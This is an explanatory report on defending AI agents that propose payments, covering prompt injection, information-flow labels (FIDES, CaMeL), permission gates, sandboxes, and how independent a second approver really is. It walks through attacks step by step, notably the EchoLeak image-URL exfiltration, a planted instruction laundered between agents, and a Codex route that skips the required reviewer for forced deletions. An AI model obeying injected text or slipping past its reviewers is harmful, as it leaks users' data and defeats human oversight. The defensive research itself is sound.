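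Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem involving a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains text asking the agent to send salary information to an outside address. A check around the email tool could block outside recipients, but it could not tell whether the user had requested the message. A gateway at the email service would receive a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to refuse all such mail or let this message through. Only the software running the agent could trace the request to the invitation, but a message that bypassed that software could be stopped only at the email service.

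The PocketOS case shows why a check on just one route is not enough. Railway's 48-hour delay protected anyone who deleted data through the website, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder called the remedy complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. In the invoice example, the company would have to make sure the assistant could not reach the bank through a browser where the manager was still logged in.

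Cloud platforms already provide part of this enforcement. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where every call passes through a permission check based on the agent's role. But the credential carries no record of the user or the task, so the check cannot verify that the manager asked for this payment.

They recommend combining several enforcement points. For the invoice, the agent's software could flag an account number that came from an email, the payment program could require a matching approval, and the bank could refuse orders from any other program. The layers would cover one another's gaps, but each one adds another place where a legitimate payment can fail.

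### What Jing measured

Jing's experiment is a rare attempt to measure each part of such a system. It assumes that the agent is hostile or controlled by an attacker. The agent can send any command, alter files after approval and try to reuse old approvals, but it cannot change the rules, the checking program or the log. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. These four roles don't by themselves show how far authority is really divided, since one administrator might control them all.

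The 313 test cases fall into five groups:

- 54 legitimate tasks;
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files;
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise;
- 31 attempts to tamper with approved work or misuse an approval;
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file.

Before testing the gate, Jing tried instructing Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then judged a sample of 150 cases, five times each. Of their 447 readable answers about openly dangerous operations, 349 (78.1%) permitted the operation.

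The 78.1% probably includes occasions when a model asked for confirmation as instructed, so it overstates how often the instruction failed. Jing counts such a request as permission, on the grounds that a lone agent might grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this measure, yet it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. The models were also inconsistent, however requests are scored. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer to all five repetitions of a case only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, so a finance manager could not predict from one successful test whether the assistant would ask next week.

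Jing then compared eight versions of the system, from an agent with no checks to the complete design. In the table below, attack success is the share of disguised operations that the system permitted. The share covers 117 of the 122 operations, because the other five could not have run on the computer.

| Version | Attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
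| Gate applying fixed rules to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system, with the file recheck | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system, with the recheck and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The table leaves out an early control, a partial build and a version that accepted only structured proposals. The structured-only version permitted 22.2% of attacks, but this is weak evidence because only 18 attacks could be written as structured proposals.

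The number of successful attacks fell from 115 to 9. The gate and the rest of the four-role system stopped 79, and the sandbox stopped 27. A sandbox limits which files and other resources a program can touch, however it phrases the command, so it caught many operations that the gate's rules had failed to recognise. Jing stresses that the separation of roles should not get credit for the whole improvement, because the sandbox alone produced the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%.

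Claude Opus 5 with only its instructions permitted 53 of the 59 disguised operations in its sample, the fewest of the three models. In both counts, an operation counts as permitted if the model asked for confirmation. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but that difference can't easily explain so large a gap.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing checked it by running 94 disguised operations against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates almost match, but the simulation had predicted success for five entirely different operations among the 94. Of the five that took effect, three deleted files inside the area where the agent had permission to work, and one was a true escape from the sandbox. In another comparison, turning the sandbox off allowed 45 of 88 operations that it had previously stopped, and no operation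 succeeded only with the sandbox on. The evidence that the sandbox helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure.

In the fault tests, Jing's system failed closed (refused to act when part of it broke) in 87.5% of cases. This is a weakness for payments, because the payment program ought to stop every time the company's rules file goes missing.

Jing ran all the cases on one Windows computer, and none involved money. A gate might work better on payments, because a command line offers many ways to write the same operation, while a payment form has a field for the account number and leaves little room for disguise. But once the connection to the bank is open, a sandbox on the company's computer cannot separate good payments from bad ones, so the company would lose much of the protection that produced the 7.7%.

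The refusals of legitimate work also came from the sandbox. Jing's simulation refused 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks, but five of those refusals happened because the simulation mistakenly treated reads as writes. The remaining six make up the 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The figure also leaves out delays, because the scoring counts a legitimate task as completed even if the gate would have stopped to ask a person.

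Jing traces the six refusals to a mismatch between two layers. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox let the agent write only to its working folder. The company could have the same problem if the manager approved the £4,800 payment and the bank then rejected it because the account's limit for new payees was £2,000.

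## Can what an agent reads still steer what it does?

In the payment system just described, the assistant cannot reach the bank, but its permissions to read email and propose payments still let it copy a fraudster's account number from an email into a proposed payment. Separate permissions limit which calls the assistant can make, but it still fills them in from whatever it has read.

The company wants most of this influence, since an assistant that ignored its email could not handle an invoice. Zhou and Zhang distinguish informing a decision from authorising it. A document can supply facts, and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the right recipient is, but reading either one does not authorise an action. Surapani and colleagues propose that software track both where content came from and who delegated authority to whom, and check both before a call runs. They point out that an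 inbox is a resource the agent needs permission to read and also a place where outsiders can leave hostile instructions.

### Instructions hidden in data

The false account number is only a piece of false information, but the same email could contain a sentence asking the assistant to send the company's contracts to an outside address. Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction.

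In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects ordinary text, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never runs the text. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection.

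David C prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a fraudster who cannot open the company's contracts might trick the assistant into opening them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting what a confused one could do. One rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant that has opened a supplier's email could then propose a payment but not release it, because the supplier can bill the company but has no authority over its money. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because the assistant could not compare the invoice with company records that the supplier has no right to see.

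Filters and special training make prompt injection harder, but determined attackers have beaten them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere on 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. When the researchers let attackers adapt to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

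Newer models resist standard attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models without any special protection, each on 949 cases containing an attack. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not show immunity, because their attacks did not adapt and a large public competition had found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.

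### A leak made of permitted steps

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security privately reported a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak. Copilot could read a great deal but could not send email, so it might have seemed a safe, read-only assistant. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how data could leave anyway:

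1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about confidential work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the outsider's server.

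The employee did not have to click anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions, its filter for outside links and its restriction on which sites could supply images. Every step used permissions that Copilot or the employee's software already had. Copilot could read the data and the software could load images, which together were enough to send the data out. An approval gate on outgoing email would not have stopped the attack, because the data did not leave by email.

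Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so EchoLeak proves there was a weakness but not that data was stolen. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called the method an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

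### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions as well as leaks. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it reads text that may be hostile, it has access to something valuable, and it can cause an effect outside. A session lasts until the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. The most serious attacks need all three properties. If a task needs all three as well, Meta says the agent must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

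The office assistant has all three if it reads outside email, sees company records and can make payments. The company could remove any one of them, but the other two would still carry some risk.

| Pair | How the company could arrange it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The assistant reads all mail and records but can only propose payments | It proposes the fraudster's account and a person approves |
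| A and C | The assistant reads outside mail and acts freely, but only in an isolated test system | The test system turns out to be connected to something that matters |
| B and C | The assistant sees records and pays, but reads mail only from trusted senders | A fraudster writes from a real supplier's mailbox, or the assistant makes a mistake |

Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that is exposed to hostile text and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, an assistant that reads outside invoices and can reach the bank has all three properties, even if it cannot open private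 files. This reading seems right, but it means the rule works only if developers correctly judge which systems are sensitive.

The pair B and C gives little protection in the invoice example if the fraudster has broken into the supplier's email, because the message then comes from a trusted sender. The PocketOS deletion happened without any hostile text, and Meta states that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

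The pair A and B is closest to dual authorisation. Meta's example is a travel assistant that must get confirmation before it books or pays, and that cannot visit web addresses it has composed itself. The second restriction is meant to block the kind of channel EchoLeak used. However, Meta sets aside results of prompt injection that it considers less serious, such as misinformation in an agent's response. A false account number in a payment proposal is misinformation of this kind, and it costs £4,800 if the manager believes it.

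Splitting the work into sessions helps only if the hostile text doesn't reach later sessions. If the assistant reads the email in one session and saves a note that quotes it, a later session that opens the note also has untrustworthy input.

### Labelling the account number

The Rule of Two gives one answer for a whole session, whereas information-flow control, which long predates AI agents, tracks each piece of data. As *Flowsh* (2026) summarises it for agents, the software labels inputs, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

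Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with the source. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the stricter label wins:

- anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted;
- anything derived from documents *x* and *y* may go only to people who may read both, so readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

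If the manager, the bookkeeper and a director may read one document, and the manager, the bookkeeper and the supplier may read another, only the manager and the bookkeeper may read a summary of both.

The policy then makes two checks. A consequential action may go ahead only if it rests on trusted data, and data may leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers. Applied to the invoice, the process runs as follows:

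1. **Label.** The software marks the manager's request and the supplier record as trusted, and the email and its attachment as untrusted. It lists only company staff as readers of the private folder.
2. **Carry forward.** The assistant reads the invoice, so its context now contains untrusted text. The software cannot tell which words influenced the model, so it marks everything the model writes from then on as untrusted, including the payment order.
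3. **Check.** The software finds the untrusted label on the payment order and blocks it or refers it to the manager. If the assistant tries to share the private folder with the supplier, the software blocks that too, because the supplier is not on the list of readers.

This simple version is safe but not very useful, because after opening one outside email, the assistant could not pay even a normal invoice to the account on file without asking. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context, so the model's decisions remain trusted. It stores the invoice in a variable, a named container, and gives the main model only the name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model with no tools extract particular fields from it.

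A trusted decision can still carry an untrusted detail. The main model decides to pay the supplier because the manager asked it to, so the decision is trusted, but the account number comes from the invoice. A policy that checked only the decision would let the money go to the fraudster. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. A payment policy could likewise accept the amount from the invoice but take the account number only from the supplier record. This would stop the £4,800 payment, as the rules program's comparison does.

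FIDES can also relax the rules for very small pieces of information. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text, because one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. But one bit is enough for payment fraud. If the main model checks whether the supplier has changed banks and acts on the answer, a fraudster can succeed by writing text that produces a yes.

It also matters where the check is applied. Costa and colleagues normally check tool calls and treat the agent's answers to its user as harmless, though they note that software can check answers too. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in an answer, so stopping that attack would require checking answers as well.

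Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, banking, messaging and travel. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks could succeed even though FIDES still hid untrusted text.

### Fewer requests for approval

Labels can also reduce how often the software interrupts people. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that asks before every consequential action with agents that ask only when an action fails the label check. The paper's own design, Prudentia, also gives the model information about the labels, so that it can plan actions that need fewer approvals.

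Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted, instead of asking about each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten separate actions. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, and counts requests across all the tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Requests for approval | Tasks completed with no request |
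|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia made 19.2 requests, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). No people took part; the researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would answer them correctly.

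Endorsement saves time because it covers more than one action, but a mistaken endorsement also covers more than one action. A manager who endorses the invoice email because the sender looks familiar also endorses the account number inside it, and every later payment that uses the number will pass the check. For payments, a company would do better to let the manager endorse only single fields, and only after phoning the supplier. Kolluri and colleagues add that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. If a model misreads an honest invoice, the wrong amount will still pass the check.

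### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. It uses two language models, as Willison had proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this second model as turning the material into a constrained form, for example by extracting client names from an email. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call.

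In the invoice example, the privileged model would write its program before either model opened the email. The program might find the week's invoices, have the quarantined model extract each amount and account number, and look up the supplier's record. It would then pay if the account matched the record and otherwise ask the manager. A line in the email asking for the company's contracts would not get them sent, because the program has no step for sending contracts and the quarantined model, which reads the line, cannot send anything.

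The email can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the privileged model had included a step to update the supplier record whenever an email announces a new account, a fraudulent email could trigger that update.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the full benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, let 4 attacks through and completed 59 tasks.

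*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are closer to the invoice. With its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%). Turning the checks off roughly doubled that rate but let some attacks succeed. Both papers propose rival systems, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so the low completion rates may partly reflect a poor fit.

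CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the privileged model must finish its program before it sees any data. For example, if an invoice included an unexpected credit note, CaMeL could not add a step to handle it, as an ordinary agent could.

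### When one agent instructs another

A company might try to separate reading from acting by using one agent for the inbox and another for payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this can fail even if CaMeL protects each agent. In their test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted a hostile instruction. A coordinating agent put the summary into a plain-language request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker's address.

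The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes from one agent to another. They fixed it by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels still attached. On average across their five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. All the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL on each agent came from boundary laundering. In the two-agent office, the inbox agent should therefore send the payment agent a form with labelled fields, never a sentence such as "please pay this invoice as the supplier asks".

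CaMeL's label tracking has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports unexpected behaviour in how labels spread, and Peters-Gill and colleagues explain one such case, which their version inherits. A value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it. If a program set "account verified" to yes because of a statement in an email, the yes could count as trusted. *CaMeLoT* also criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local". They check each call at the moment it happens, so they could miss a duplicate payment.

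### False facts with the right label

Even perfect tracking would record only where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. If the supplier really has changed banks, the software will treat the new number as untrusted and hold up a legitimate payment until someone checks it. Accepting a wrong number as trusted is more dangerous. If a bookkeeper copied the fraudster's number into the supplier record last week, the assistant can follow the manager's request exactly, take the account from the approved source, pass every label check and pay the fraudster.

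Neither FIDES nor CaMeL can determine who owns an account, so the manager has to call the supplier before anyone enters the new account number in the company's records.

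## What makes the second authoriser an independent check?

When the manager rings the supplier about the new account, the payment no longer depends on the assistant alone. The call protects the company only if the assistant has no other way to pay and the manager would notice the assistant's mistakes. Researchers can measure how many parties an action requires, but whether the second party would catch a mistake depends on who it is and where it gets its information.

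### Counting who has to agree

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how many parties an agent system really requires. (This is a different Jing from the one who tested the four-role system.) It starts from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, because a permission setting can block one route to an outcome and leave another open.

For each outcome, they look for minimal sufficient coalitions. A coalition of people, AI agents or both is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome together, and minimal if they could no longer do so without any one of its members.

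Their example is a bank that may owe a client compensation, in three versions:

- **Bank A:** the case handler has no access to payments. No coalition can compensate the client.
- **Bank B:** the case handler can pay directly. The case handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition.
- **Bank C:** the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one. The minimal sufficient coalition is the two of them together.

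Two formulas summarise a whole system. Let n be the number of outcomes on the researchers' list, r the number that the system can achieve by any route, and m(x) the size of the smallest coalition that can achieve outcome x. Then:

- system authority: v = r / n
- authority separation: m̄ = (the sum of m(x) over the r achievable outcomes) / r

If compensation is the only outcome on the list, Bank A has v = 0 and no value for m̄, Bank B has v = 1 and m̄ = 1, and Bank C has v = 1 and m̄ = 2. Bank B can do more than Bank A, and Bank C can do the same as Bank B but with two parties instead of one.

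The measure uses the smallest coalition because an agent can take the easiest route. If Bank C's case handler found an old payment screen that skipped the reviewer, m(x) would fall to 1, even if every payment last year had gone through review.

### Results for 13 configurations

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Their list of 599 outcomes includes reading private files, granting access and deploying software. Two pairs of the 13 configurations had identical results, so each pair shares a row below.

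| Configuration | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Not achievable | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by user or by reviewer model | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
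| Gemini, auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, "yolo" | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, "yolo" with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

For Codex, 318 of the 597 achievable outcomes in the approval modes need one party and 279 need two, so the average is (318 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467 parties per outcome.

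Full access adds only two outcomes to those Codex can achieve. Its main effect is to remove the second party from the other 279, which raises the share of outcomes Codex can achieve alone from 53% to 100%.

OpenCode's plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the command line, which can edit the same files. The agent can also pass the job to a helper agent that has a command line. All 537 outcomes therefore remain achievable, each by a single party. Gemini's plan mode removes the command line, and its achievable outcomes drop from 552 to 76.

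An assistant can also bypass a required reviewer in Codex. Codex normally refuses a forced deletion or sends it for review. But an assistant can open a permitted command-line session and type the deletion there, where Codex does not check again. Inside the working folder, the deletion can then go ahead without review. Outside the folder, the sandbox still blocks it unless the reviewer agrees. Chen and colleagues reported this gap and a similar one in OpenCode to the developers in September 2026.

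Other gaps may remain. A newly found route can lower the number of parties that an achievable outcome needs but never raise it, so each m(x) is an upper limit. The average m̄ could still rise if the new route made a previously unachievable outcome possible with several parties. The average also gives every outcome equal weight, so a company worried about fraud should care less about m̄ than about m(x) for sending money to a new account.

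### A required reviewer or another key-holder

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects, which the paper separates by scoring each party. For each outcome, a party gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or 0 if it belongs to none. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex asks the user for approval, the assistant scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764 and the user scores 0.233.

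Codex can also start further assistants with the same permissions. Each scores 0.764, the same as the original, because it can do everything the original can. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. What they call authority separation occurs when model review is switched on in Gemini's "yolo" mode. The assistant's score then falls from 0.916 to 0.468, because almost every outcome now needs the reviewer as well.

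Suppose the company gives a second assistant its own bank login and tells it to check the first one's payments. Either assistant can now send the £4,800 alone, even though the arrangement looks like maker-checker on a diagram. To separate the two roles, the company must take away the first assistant's login and limit the second to approving or refusing payments.

Some reviewers can also act alone. In one of Codex's approval modes, a language model named Guardian reviews the 279 outcomes that need two parties, but it can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself. Of those, 104 are reads, and the rest include changes to running sessions. Jing cites an industry analysis that raises a related danger, which is that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", although a person cannot approve their own.

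### Three kinds of independence

Codex has the same separation score, 1.467, whether a person or Guardian is the approver. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a full party regardless of independence or diligence, so a reviewer that approved everything would score as well as a careful one. They add that people accept most permission prompts.

Engineers who check safety-critical software faced the question of independence long ago. A National Academies report on Space Shuttle software calls independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of outside verification. NASA divides independence into technical, managerial and cost independence. A checking team with its own methods could therefore still lack independence if the project manager controlled its budget.

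For an agent's proposals, three kinds of independence matter:

- **Independence of information:** the approver learns the relevant facts by a route that the proposer does not control.
- **Independence of interest:** the approver gains nothing from a wrong approval and can refuse without being punished for it.
- **Independence of causes of error:** whatever led the proposer to make a mistake does not make the approver more likely to miss it.

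Saltzer and Schroeder argue that two keys protect against deception, breach of trust and accident, in a passage Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*. Deceiving both keyholders is harder if they get their information separately. A breach of trust by one is less likely to spread if they have different interests, and an accident is less likely to affect both if their errors have different causes. Two keys give little of this protection if both keyholders read the same forged email.

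### Five possible approvers

| Approver | Information | Interest | Causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | Knows what they asked for, but may see only the assistant's account of the payment | Wants the task finished | Repeats any mistake in the original request |
| A second person | Separate only if they open the records themselves | Separate unless they answer to the first person | Partly shared, through the same training and routines |
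| A fixed rule | The records that the company connects to it | None | Gaps left by whoever wrote it |
| Another language model | Usually the same documents | No stake in the payment | Often shared, including any hostile text in the documents |
| The bank or the supplier | Their own records | Their own business | Mostly separate |

The user is the only one of the five who can say whether "deal with this week's invoices" was meant to cover this payment, so the user is a good check on overreach by the agent. But a user who has been fooled by a fraudster's email will ask for the payment and then approve it. The user's approval also doesn't prevent fraud by the user.

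A second person can help with both problems. EU law already requires two people to separately confirm some biometric identifications. But a junior clerk who approves the director's payments adds little independence of interest, because the clerk could lose their job for refusing.

A fixed rule is independent in that its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proposal, but the company has to write the rule well. If the rule approves any payment under £5,000 to an account on file, a fraudster who has got a false account into the file can pass the check by keeping each invoice at £4,800.

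No single approver on this list is an independent check on every part of the payment. The supplier is the best source for its own bank details and wants the money to arrive, but it is a poor check on the amount because it gains from an overcharge. The bank can see the payment order and its own customers' accounts, but not the invoice.

### Two checks that each miss one in ten

Independence of causes of error has a numerical form. Suppose two checks examine the same fraudulent payments. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each check misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

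joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each check misses 10%, then p₁p₂ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each square root is √0.09 = 0.3, and their product is 0.09.

- With independent misses (ρ = 0), both checks miss 1%.
- With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.055, or 5.5%.
- With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 10%, and the second check is useless.

Out of 1,000 fraudulent invoices, the first check lets through 100. A second check that also misses 10% of frauds cuts this to 10 if its errors are independent of the first's, but only to 55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An independent check that misses half of all frauds would do slightly better than the correlated one, letting through 50. A less accurate check with its own source of information can therefore be worth more than an accurate one that tends to miss the same frauds as the first.

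### Do language models share their mistakes?

Using a second language model as the approver is cheap and fast, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, even if it comes from another developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

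Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

The 60% describes which wrong answer two models give once both have erred, not how often they err together, so it is not a value of ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% of cases would both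 miss the same case about 4.5% of the time.

Kohli then converted the correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

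In Kohli's comparison, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the 2.2 to 2.5 for panels of models. The human figure is less certain because Kohli estimated it by drawing ten labels at a time from the pooled answers, and used the same pool to determine the correct answers.

#### Choosing a different developer

Choosing a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors came from two different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the panel's value to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes.

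Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read each judgement from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because ρ affects only the second term of the formula, while the models' individual error rates affect both. A company choosing a model to check its assistant should probably look first for an accurate one.

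Two accurate models can jointly miss fewer frauds than two less accurate ones, even if their errors are more correlated. If two models each missed 2% of frauds and their misses had a correlation of 0.7, both would miss about 1.4% of frauds. That is far better than 5.5%, but the second model would catch less than a third of the frauds the first one missed.

#### Adding judges, or changing their kind

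A bigger panel has the same limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a question they all get wrong. On open-ended mathematics and coding, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs of models implied. On multiple-choice questions, it almost never happened.

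The votes can also be weighted. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found that judges endorsed answers too readily when models depended more strongly on one another. Giving dependent models less weight improved a panel of three over a simple majority vote. Kohli had less success, as the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine judges and nine independent ones.

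Even a different type of automated judge may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of system for scoring work. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper tested only two decision models, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct scores.

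None of these experiments involved payments. Comparing two account numbers is easier than judging whether one sentence implies another, so good models may rarely get it wrong. But the experiments also didn't have both models read a document written by a fraudster. Gorbett and colleagues also expect errors to correlate more when one model reviews another's output than when both judge the same fixed claims.

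#### Finding shared errors without the answers

*Pramana* (2026) objects to any use of model reviewers as a safety gate. Measuring how often a reviewer is wrong requires the right answers, and getting those may require a better reviewer, whose error rate is also unknown. This objection is weaker for payments than for most tasks, because an unpaid supplier eventually complains and the company learns which approvals were wrong, though too late to stop the payments.

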